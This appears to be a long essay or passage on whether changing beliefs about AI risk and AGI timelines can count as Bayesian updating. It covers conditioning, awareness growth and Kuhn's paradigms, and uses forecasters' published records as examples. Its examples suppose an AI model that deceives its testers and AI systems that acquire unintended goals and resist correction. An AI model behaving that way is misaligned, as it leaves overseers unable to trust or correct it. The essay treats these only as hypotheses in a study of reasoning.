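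Some moderate views about AI have the same structure. A person may think that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and that there is almost no risk without it. She should expect to grow more worried as it becomes clear that such AI is coming, and calmer again once it has arrived and done no harm.

Even so, seeing no sign can raise the woman's credence only from 8% to 10%, because an event with a probability of 80% can multiply a credence by at most 1.25. If she jumps to 50%, the missing sign cannot justify it. The example also assumes that she can't hear from upstream whether the waterfall is big. If she could expect to hear a big one, hearing nothing should reassure her.

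Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI who said in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. This position violates the expectation rule, because if observing something would raise a person's credence, failing to observe it must lower that credence at least a little.

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspects that people worried about AI break this rule collectively. He compares their talk of the threat to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He proposes that they pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025. Anyone who thinks an uneventful 2028 should not reassure them at all must also accept that an eventful one should not alarm them more.

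### When the gut lags behind the head

Carlsmith attributes his own predictable updates to a gap between his explicit beliefs and his gut sense of what is real. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town resembling the game *The Sims*, where the characters hosted a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw a picture of the town, he felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation himself. Yet he would earlier have said that somebody would very probably build such a thing, and a friend had predicted something like it a few months before. Carlsmith also compares people thinking about AI to young men who sign up for a war. If asked, they might have said that the trenches would be terrible, but they did not feel it until they got there. If he is right, what feels like a leap can be a delayed reaction to information the person already had.

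The delay can make a person's estimates inconsistent. Suppose she is asked about GPT-6 in advance, feels little, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. With an 80% chance of a scary smart GPT-6, her overall credence is 18%. She then agrees to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. She thinks this a good deal because she expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her. But when GPT-6 arrives she is frightened and her credence jumps to 50%. The ticket is now worth $50 to her, and she has to part with it for $30. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

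Her earlier 20% and her later 50% cannot both be right, but the inconsistency does not show which is wrong. Carlsmith considers someone with a phobia of flying who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she boards. She should not raise her estimate today to match. However, he is inclined to trust his future self about AI, because that self will have more data and better understand what a word like "superintelligence" means. He admits this is a judgment call. He would also defer to a future self who met advanced AI and felt less afraid.

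The comparison with flying is fair, but it doesn't settle whether someone who grows more worried about AI is like the phobic passenger. The passenger can check her fear against accident statistics, and she learns nothing about the engines by taking her seat. But someone who uses a new AI model may learn things that no description had conveyed, such as how it behaves when a task goes wrong, and to that extent her worry is a response to evidence. If she can't name anything she learned, either her feelings have caught up with what she already believed or she has only had a fright, and she will have to go back to the arguments to find out which. There are no accident statistics for superintelligence, so a skeptic can reasonably suspect that the fright is the better explanation.

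Experiments give little reason to trust the strength of one's reaction to evidence, whether that reaction is more worry or less. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A stream of minor AI news could therefore make people too worried or too relaxed, while a very informative result might change their views too little.

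Carlsmith also warns against using the 1/x rule as an excuse for not changing one's mind. A person who used to say 0.00002% may now find 20% plausible. Under the old estimate, the chance of ever reaching 20% was at most one in a million, so this person may be tempted to settle on a lower number. But the old estimate may simply have been badly chosen. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The estimate has risen by a factor of 10¹⁰, but not because the person received extraordinary evidence. In such cases, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number.

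This is a real concession to the leap account. Someone who discards her prior because it was a mistake has not conditioned on anything, at least not in the simple way the rule describes. She can use Carlsmith's rules to find that her credences are inconsistent, but she needs something else to fix them.

### A test based on how much people change their minds

Carlsmith says his own concern varies from day to day. Sometimes he can't see how things could go well, and sometimes the story of an AI takeover seems suspiciously specific to him. He also mentions Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which part is salient. Some variation is compatible with Bayesian updating, and Augenblick and Rabin (2021) worked out how much in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. Their test doesn't require knowing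 what evidence the person saw.

They measure how much someone changes her mind by squaring each change in her credence and adding up the squares. They call the total her movement. If her credence is p, they measure her uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero when she is certain either way. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, suppose her credence changes from a to b. Her movement minus the reduction in her uncertainty is

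(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b)

By the expectation rule, the average value of b is a, so the right side averages zero.

For example, suppose someone about to watch two tosses of a fair coin gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first toss lands tails, her credence drops to zero and her movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, her credence rises to 50%, and the second toss then takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

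Now suppose a person starts with a 5% credence in AI catastrophe. Her uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so her expected movement is at most 0.0475, however much she reads. Suppose her credence goes from 5% to 30%, back to 10% and then up to 40%. Her movement is

0.25² + 0.20² + 0.30² = 0.1925

This is about four times the most she could have expected, and she is also much less certain than she was at the start.

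That still doesn't prove that she is irrational, because the rule is about averages. A Bayesian's credence could move as much as hers up to about a quarter of the time without pushing the average above 0.0475. The 1/x rule sets a stricter limit on her path. The chance of rising from 5% to 30% is at most one in six. The chance of then falling to 10% is at most seven in nine, because her credence that there will be no catastrophe rises from 70% to 90%. The chance of later rising from 10% to 40% is at most one in four. Multiplying these gives a limit of about 3%. But if a thousand perfect Bayesians kept such records, about thirty could show swings like these, and those are the records that other people would notice and share.

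A single person who changes her mind too smoothly is even harder to detect. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who has a 50% chance of getting through a campaign without a gaffe, and who will win the election if he does. Each day without a gaffe makes an observer slightly more confident that he will win. If he wins, her credence will have risen from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with hardly any total movement by the test's measure, and there was a 50% chance of this from the start. So if someone's concern or skepticism about AI has grown steadily for years, the test cannot show from that record alone that they reasoned badly.

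Lucky and unlucky cases average out over many records. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters, who updated their predictions on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable trait. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once the economists had removed very rapid price changes. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) surveyed Americans' wage expectations and found that movement was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. Careless answers also inflate movement, but their simulations suggest that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

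Beliefs can move too much when people overreact to new evidence or give the prior too little weight, and too little when they underreact or give the prior too much weight. A large enough set of records of beliefs about AI risk could therefore show which kind of error is more common among concerned and skeptical people. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only where total movement is at least 3. Bayesians who start at 5% move by at most 0.0475 each on average, so reaching that total would take at least 64 of them.

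### Published records of changing forecasts

The fullest public records concern timelines (when advanced AI will arrive) rather than AI risk. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, lists past forecasts by two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives the year by which each thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

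| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Both men moved a long way towards earlier dates and then a few years back. One of the moves back followed good news for anyone who wants more time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Kokotajlo endorsed the direction of Greenblatt's update when he moved his median to the end of 2029. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's medians for AGI about a year and a half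 earlier, because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

This record doesn't fit either of the two tests above. Augenblick and Rabin's test works because a credence always lies between 0 and 1, which gives each change a natural scale. A date has no such scale, so a jump of twenty years may be huge or trivial depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. Medians can also move predictably without any mistake. A forecaster who is sure that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always put the median about six and a half years away, so each uneventful year will push the date back by a year. This partly answers Valentine's complaint that AGI always seems to be just around the corner. But after ten uneventful years, which would have a probability of only 35% on the forecaster's theory, the forecaster should begin to doubt it.

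Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, which is ordinary updating on a surprise. He has forgotten why he moved it to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. This could be reasonable deference to well-informed colleagues, or it could be the kind of predictable social drift that, according to Dorst, standard Bayesian updating cannot explain.

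The group's largest recent change came in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

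By the formula above, an event with a probability of 4% can multiply a credence by up to 25. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If METR's finding had a 4% chance, a starting credence of just over 2% could have been enough to reach that view. Kokotajlo's was probably well above that, since he had already given even odds that AI able to replace a company's software engineers would arrive by November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

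Part of the November update was literal conditioning. The forecasters discarded the simulated futures from their model that did not match METR's estimate, and the median arrival date among the rest was February 2027. But the estimate was so improbable under the model that it was also evidence that the model was wrong. The forecasters therefore looked for errors in the model, without reaching strong conclusions, and compared it with simpler methods, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their final forecasts combined the conditioning with their judgment about how far to trust the model.

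Other writers disagreed about whether the update was late or excessive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that many people who changed their timelines after the report were making up for an earlier failure to update, which is essentially Carlsmith's diagnosis. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He also worried that some were now going too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report is evidence about how far AI can automate AI research, not about whether an AI that excels at research would soon surpass experts at everything else. In Tadepalli's view, the likelihood ratio on that second question is about 1, so people who already doubted that step have no reason to change their minds.

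Repeated surveys of experts are of limited use for testing how individuals update their views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several. In one by Müller and Bostrom, experts gave roughly even odds of high-level machine intelligence by mid-century. Later surveys by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 2061 and then, in 2023, 2047. If different people answer each time, the median can change even if nobody has changed their mind. The results also depend on how the questions are worded.

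The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the first problem by questioning the same panel repeatedly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, one model had already reached the range that the median panelist predicted for the end of the year on one measure of AI ability. If the panelists also gave repeated credences on a yes-or-no question about catastrophe, researchers could eventually apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to those credences.

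None of these changes in timelines directly changes AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That probability depends both on whether advanced AI arrives and on how dangerous it is if it does. With Carlsmith's 2021 figures, becoming certain that advanced AI will arrive by 2070 would raise the risk only from 5% to about 8%. For someone already sure it would arrive this century, moving the date from 2030 to 2027 changes the risk only if an earlier arrival is more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues think it is, because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. A skeptic who expects today's safety methods to keep working could accept their date and barely change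 her estimate of the risk.

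## Can conditioning handle a possibility one had never considered?

Suppose a woman can imagine only two outcomes for AI. She gives 70% to AI remaining a useful tool and 30% to somebody using it to do enormous harm. Then a friend describes a third outcome that she had never considered. Developers might train a powerful system that ends up with goals they did not intend, and it might resist their attempts to correct it. She has no idea yet how likely this is, but her credences already add up to 100%, so she has none left to give it.

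Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had never considered before. It is a hard case for the updating account because conditioning only redistributes credence among possibilities a person already considers. To get a credence in a new possibility N by conditioning on evidence E, the woman would need the ratio P(N and E) / P(E), but she has never had a credence in "N and E". More evidence would not have helped her find N either, because her credences in "tool" and "misuse" would still have added up to 100% after every update.

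She did learn that her friend said this. But to condition on the remark, she would need an earlier view of how probable it was that her friend would say it if N was true, and she had no view about N at all. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, conclude that she has revised her set of possibilities rather than learned something about it. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and learns nothing else about it. He may change his methods of proof and his beliefs about what is true without having learned that any particular claim is true.

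### Keeping some credence for "something else"

One repair is to reserve some credence for possibilities one hasn't considered. If the woman had started with 66.5% for "tool", 28.5% for "misuse" and 5% for "something else", she could take N's share out of the 5% and leave the other two unchanged. The philosopher Abner Shimony called a hypothesis like "something else" a catch-all.

People often have good reason to reserve some probability for possibilities they haven't considered. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point out that early industrialists could not have allowed for a global greenhouse effect, which was beyond the science of their time. Someone who knows this history can expect a powerful new technology to have effects that nobody has listed. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest basing the size of the reserve on how often a person has overlooked things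 in the past.

The problem arises when the woman has to update on new evidence. Suppose researchers catch a model deceiving its testers, and she thinks this had a 10% probability under both the hypothesis that AI will remain a tool and the hypothesis that people will misuse it. To update, she also needs the probability of the deception if "something else" is true. Her credence in "something else" falls from 5% to 0.5% if she chooses 1%, but rises to 21% if she chooses 50%. It is unclear how she could choose, because "something else" includes futures in which deception is very likely and futures in which it hardly ever happens. Salmon, who preferred to compare only theories that somebody had stated, called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable.

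Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that she can understand the catch-all properly. To grasp "everything I have not thought of", she would need some idea of the full set of possibilities, which she lacks. A theorist could instead treat her as having unknowingly given the catch-all a credence of zero, but then conditioning could never bring her to take N seriously.

### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that needs no catch-all. They called it reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of something new, she makes room for it by shrinking her old credences in proportion. For any two of her old possibilities A and B,

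P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P stands for her credences before her awareness grew and P⁺ for her credences afterwards. The woman must therefore keep "tool" and "misuse" in the ratio 7:3. Each row of this table does so.

| AI remains a tool | People misuse it | AI resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| 69.3% | 29.7% | 1% |
| 63% | 27% | 10% |
| 35% | 15% | 50% |

The motive is the same as for conditioning, which leaves unchanged whatever the new information does not affect. Hearing that an AI might resist correction gives the woman no obvious reason to change how likely she thinks misuse is relative to AI remaining a tool. If she later ruled out the third possibility, conditioning would return her from any of these rows to 70% and 30%.

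The rule does not settle which row she should choose. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that it does not fully determine the new credences, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. For disputes about AI risk, this gap is large. A skeptic in the top row and a concerned person in the bottom row have both followed the rule, and they disagree only about the number it leaves open.

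The arguments for conditioning do not easily lead to a better rule. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence. Several standard defences of conditioning concern how a person should plan to respond to each thing she might learn. The woman can decide today what she would think if a test caught a model lying, but she cannot plan how to respond to an idea she has never had, because making the plan would require having the idea. When Pettigrew adapts six of these defences to awareness growth, some permit any new credences, and others forbid changes that seem reasonable.

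He does give a betting argument against leaving the new possibility at zero. With credences of 70% and 30%, the woman should be willing to pay $70 for a ticket that returns $100 if AI remains a tool, and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if people misuse it. While she recognised only these two outcomes, she was sure to get her $100 back. Now she can see a third outcome in which both tickets are worthless, so she may lose $100 and cannot gain anything. Any credence above zero in the third outcome solves the problem, because she would then pay less than $100 for the pair. The argument gives her a reason to assign N a credence above zero, but it doesn't help her choose between 1% and 50%.

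### When the old ratios should change

Reverse Bayesianism also seems to give wrong answers in some cases. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely compared with their just being good friends, because the party would explain what he saw equally well.

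The woman could be in the same position. Suppose her 30% for misuse rested partly on reports of AI systems doing damage that nobody admitted requesting, and she had assumed that somebody was lying. If systems can acquire goals that nobody intended, those reports are weaker evidence of a malicious user. She might reasonably move to 64% for "tool", 16% for "misuse" and 20% for the new possibility, which changes the ratio of "tool" to "misuse" from 7:3 to 4:1.

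A defender of the rule can reply that her awareness grew first, leaving the ratio at 7:3, and that she then learned something that changed it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since nothing happened after the first that she could have learned from. She had read the reports long before, much as Einstein knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before he had the theory that explained it.

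They think the rule can fail even when a person only subdivides possibilities she already has. For example, she expects the local cinema to show a foreign film, either a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy dialogue. Because she associates easy dialogue with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since loosened the rule in a different way, so that a discovery can rule out something the person used to take seriously.

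*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents two cases that are harder to repair, because they have the same form but call for different answers. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower, and assign a probability of 50% to the landlord and 50% to Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also assign 50% to "a tenant is singing". You then realise there may be a second tenant. If you keep the landlord and "a tenant" at 1:1, each stays at 50%. If you also keep the landlord and Bob at 1:1, Bob stays at 50% too, which leaves 0% for the second tenant. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob at 1:1 and let "a tenant" rise above 50%.

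In the other case, a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe it has a lion on its tails side. You give 50% to heads, 50% to tails and 50% to "the lion lands face up". Then you find out that some coins of this kind have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. This time you should keep heads and tails equal, and take the credence for Stonehenge from the 50% you gave to the lion. Your credences were the same in both cases before your awareness grew, so a rule that depends only on those credences cannot give the right answer in both.

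The same ambiguity affects how worried the woman should become. Before her friend spoke, she thought that AI would do enormous harm only if people misused it, so her credence in "misuse" and in "enormous harm" was the same, 30%. If she arrived at that number by thinking about criminals and hostile governments, her case is like the singer in the shower. She should keep the 7:3 ratio between "tool" and "misuse", and if she gives 10% to the new possibility, that AI systems resist correction, her credence in enormous harm rises to 37%. If she instead got her 30% from the record of how often powerful technologies do enormous harm, whatever the cause, her case is like the coin. She should keep "tool" at 70% and enormous harm at 30%, and divide the 30% into, say, 20% for misuse and 10% for systems that resist correction.

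Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The person first revises her picture of the possibilities, which includes deciding which of her old claims correspond to which new ones. She then extends her credences to the new picture, and a version of reverse Bayesianism can guide this second stage. Roussos's model does not settle how she should match old claims to new ones, but he proposes that she do so conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning the discovery has not disturbed. He calls this proposal partial. For the woman, it means asking whether her 30% was really about misuse or about harm. That is the right question, but she answers it by remembering how she reasoned, not by conditioning.

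People usually learn of a new possibility together with evidence for it. Piermont (2021) proposes in *Unforeseen Evidence* that a person should extend her old credences to the finer set of possibilities and then condition on the evidence as usual. Suppose a patient gives 50% to disease A and 25% each to B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that the patient's test results rule out one of them. The patient must keep his credences in A and B at a ratio of 2:1, and both should rise, or at least not fall.

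But the method hardly constrains him if the evidence could be true or false under every possibility he had considered. Suppose the friend convinces the woman that developers cannot reliably control which goals a system acquires. This could be true whether AI remains a tool or people misuse it, and she had never asked how likely it was in either case. If she decides it would hold in a tenth of her "tool" futures and nine-tenths of her "misuse" futures, conditioning on it lowers the probability of "tool" from 70% to 21%. If she reverses the two fractions, the probability rises to 95%. Piermont calls learning something of this kind a paradigm shift, and thinks it right that Bayesianism puts almost no constraint on how beliefs change in response.

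### De Canson's reply: the possibility was there all along

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that the standard theory handles awareness growth well, whereas all these proposals assume that it is a special problem for the theory. Bayesian norms require anyone who has a credence in a claim to have one in its denial too, so someone who wonders whether it will rain is also considering that it might not. In the same way, a person who considers that AI might remain a tool or that people might misuse it is also considering that neither will happen, unless it is logically necessary that one of them will. The catch-all is therefore already among the possibilities that any rational person with an incomplete list has in view, and is not something Bayesians add to leave room for later surprises.

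On this account, awareness growth is always refinement, which means dividing up a possibility that one already held. At first, the woman lumps together all the futures in which AI neither remains a tool nor falls into the wrong hands. After her friend has spoken, she can distinguish the futures in that group where systems resist correction from the rest. She keeps all her old possibilities and makes the same kind of distinction as when she learns to separate misuse by criminals from misuse by governments. Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all but grant that it would provide the kind of generality they want from a theory of awareness growth.

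De Canson also answers the complaint that nobody can assign the catch-all a probability. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives someone a book, they have good reason to expect something other than an ordinary novel or a volume of poems, even if they have no idea what kind of book it is. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have turned out to be false can be fairly sure that nobody has thought of the true theory yet. Hypotheses that people can state are often no easier to assess. The woman knows exactly what misuse means, but she would struggle to say how probable it is that a model will deceive its testers if people are going to misuse AI. If Bayesians refused to work with any hypothesis that is hard to assess, they would have to give up much of what they study.

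This is a good answer to the objection that the catch-all is uniquely defective. The woman had trouble choosing between 1% and 50% for the deceptive model because she had little evidence, which is an ordinary problem.

### Does the reply work for someone at 70% and 30%?

Since the woman's credences add up to 100%, the answer depends on what she meant by them. She was probably speaking loosely, as people do when they say a coin will land heads or tails without denying that it could land on its edge. If her real credences were 66.5%, 28.5% and 5% for "neither", de Canson's account fits her well. She might divide the 5% into 3% for systems that resist correction and 2% for everything else.

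As long as her credence in "neither" stays at 5%, learning to draw the new distinction cannot raise N above 5%. Raising N from 3% to 20% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, and raising it to 50% requires a ratio of about 32. If she leaves the conversation at 50%, most of the change must have come from her friend's reasons or from a mistake, and little of it from the novelty of the idea.

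Mahtani offers a way to find out whether a person had such a reserve. Suppose you discover that Bob's flat has a second tenant, a possibility that had never crossed your mind. You will be mildly surprised if it is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, but astonished if you have known Bob and his landlord for years and often stay in their cosy flat. The difference suggests that you already had some attitude towards the possibility. We could likewise ask whether the woman would have bet, a week earlier, that AI's most important effects would involve neither its use as a tool nor its misuse. If she would have paid $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if this is true, then she had a credence of about 5% that she had never put into words.

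Even then, conditioning did not produce the division into 3% and 2% unless she already had a hidden credence in each part. De Canson sets out to show that Bayesians can represent awareness growth. She explains where the credence for a new possibility comes from, but leaves open which credences a person should adopt when awareness grows.

The reply works less well if the woman really meant 100%. She may have been certain, after thinking about it, that nothing else could happen. In that case "neither" had a credence of zero, and conditioning cannot raise the credence of either half of it above zero. Or she may have reasoned that a machine does only what somebody makes it do, so any disaster must by definition be misuse. De Canson says that people who are mistaken in this way about what is possible do not give the missing possibility a credence of zero, because they do not entertain it at all.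 They have made a logical mistake, and Bayesians already had a problem with logical mistakes before anyone raised awareness growth.

That is a fair defence of standard Bayesianism against the charge that awareness growth is a new difficulty. It helps the updating account less, because that account has to explain how the woman changed her mind whether the difficulty is old or new. She discovered that her list was incomplete, and conditioning cannot represent that discovery if the list left no room for other possibilities.

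### Hearing the argument for the first time, or for the hundredth

Awareness growth gives the leap account real but limited support when someone first hears about AI risk. She has to decide how much credence to give the new possibility, and whether her old estimates were about misuse or about harm in general, and conditioning settles neither question. Once she has decided, she can condition on any evidence that comes with the idea as usual. The change also usually affects only related beliefs. Pettigrew observes that a person who discovers a new political category may have to rethink what she believes about a friend's politics, but not what she believes about her breakfast or the number of white rhinos in the wild. He allows that a discovery can occasionally shake someone so badly that she abandons her prior altogether.

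Few people are entirely new to the idea of AI risk. Anyone who has seen a film about rebellious robots has met a crude version of it, and probably gave it some tiny chance of really happening. If so, hearing the serious version is more like getting new evidence for an old hypothesis than like the mathematician's first encounter with the Riemann hypothesis.

New possibilities can also make people less worried. A concerned person may have assumed that AIs will be harmless until they are suddenly too strong to stop, and never considered the long middle period that Barnett and colleagues expect. She too has to assign the new possibility a probability, and she can choose 1% or 50% without breaking any rule about ratios.

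Awareness growth explains much less about someone who has known the argument for years. The AI safety employee who came to feel the risk "in my bones" had long had a credence in doom, so the novelty of the possibility cannot explain the change. Someone with such a credence can condition on new evidence, at least if she also has a view of how probable that evidence was.

A defender of the leap account might answer that a person can know an argument without being aware of it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. This includes absent-mindedness, such as forgetting about one's health when choosing a career. So somebody who can recite the case for AI risk but never thinks of it when planning her life may count as unaware of it. But when she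 is reminded of it, she can recall her earlier credence and does not have to invent one. If that credence was 10% yesterday, the reminder alone gives her no reason to raise it to 30% today.

She may also learn of a route to disaster that she had never pictured. This is awareness growth within a possibility she already took seriously. If she gave loss of control a 10% probability and now sees two ways it could happen, their probabilities should still add up to 10% unless she has a reason to change the total. The film-goer had such a reason, because the distinction he had just noticed was connected to something he already believed about the cinema's owner. Unless she knows of such a connection or has new evidence, awareness growth does not justify a higher number.

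## Can a change in standards of evidence be an update?

Someone who has known the case for AI risk for years may start or stop worrying because her standards of evidence change, which changes the likelihood ratios she assigns. Conditioning uses likelihood ratios to revise credences, but it is less obvious whether it can also revise the ratios.

### Kuhn's case that proof runs out

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists do most of their work within a paradigm, a shared framework from which they take their problems, methods and idea of a good solution. When two paradigms compete, their supporters disagree about all three. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Lavoisier and his followers, who explained burning by oxygen,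 had no answer to that question and cared more about careful weighing. Each side did better by its own standard, but neither could use that as an argument against the other without assuming that its own standard was the right one.

In a later essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn recalls concluding that choices between theories "cannot be resolved by proof" and that understanding them requires studying "techniques of persuasion". Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804. Kuhn thought Priestley held out unreasonably long, but could find no moment at which the resistance became unscientific.

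The dispute about AI risk partly fits this pattern. Barnett and colleagues, who complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offered almost no experiments, wanted measured results about existing systems. The forum participant who answered that the case must be partly logical was working on a different problem, what much stronger systems would do, and counted a sound argument as progress on it. Forecasters on the two sides have also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps.

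Critics took Kuhn to mean that science is irrational, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos spoke of "mob psychology". Kuhn denied this. In the later essay he lists five standards that scientists share even when their paradigms differ. A good theory should agree with observation, be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, reach beyond the facts it was designed to explain, be simple, and lead to new findings. But these criteria are imprecise and can conflict, for example when one theory is more accurate and its rival has a broader scope. Kuhn therefore says they work more like values than rules. Scientists who share them can weigh them differently and choose different theories, each for good reasons, and the group usually comes to agree.

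This position is much more modest, but the word "values" is open to objection. As John Norton points out in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, if two people disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, whereas people can legitimately hold different values. The word therefore suggests that scientists are free to choose their criteria. But some standards of evidence clearly rest on facts. For example, "Long theoretical arguments about new technology usually go wrong" is a claim about the world that somebody could check.

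### Salmon's reply

Kuhn supposed, for the sake of discussion, that every scientist calculates the probability of a theory by some Bayesian algorithm. He still thought their algorithms would differ, because each scientist has to complete the algorithm with subjective judgments. Salmon replied that scientists can all use the same algorithm, Bayes's theorem, with different inputs.

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, finds a place in Bayes's theorem for Kuhn's criteria. He treats simplicity and consistency as grounds for a theory's prior. Accuracy, scope and fruitfulness affect the likelihoods, since a false theory would probably not match many results or lead to new discoveries. Scientists still need judgment to apply the criteria. For example, a physicist may distrust a theory that needs too many kinds of particle, but an archaeologist would think drought alone too simple an explanation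 for why people abandoned a large settlement in fourteenth-century Arizona. In the longer of his two papers, Salmon leaves scope out of the calculation because it concerns how much a theory tells us, not how probable the theory is. He classified the same criterion in two ways, so turning standards into numbers is not a mechanical task.

His next step is to compare two theories directly. For theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E, Bayes's theorem gives

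P(T₁ | E) = P(T₁) × P(E | T₁) / P(E)

P(T₂ | E) = P(T₂) × P(E | T₂) / P(E)

To work out P(E), a scientist would have to know how probable the evidence is if neither theory is true, which brings in the catch-all. But both lines contain the same P(E), so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

So although the woman's guess about the catch-all made a big difference in the previous section, it doesn't affect her ratio between "tool" and "misuse", which stays at 7:3.

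Salmon's account fits some cases of stubborn resistance well. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster rejected the wave theory of light, while admitting that no other theory had explained or predicted as much. He found it implausible that an invisible ether fills all of space to carry the waves. He had also discovered that a gas can block light of one precise wavelength and let through light of almost the same wavelength, and he could not imagine how waves would do that. He gave the ether a lower prior than his colleagues did, and his own discovery a lower probability if the wave theory was true, so we need not suppose that he reasoned by a different logic. He was right about the ether, although physicists gave up his preferred particle theory too.

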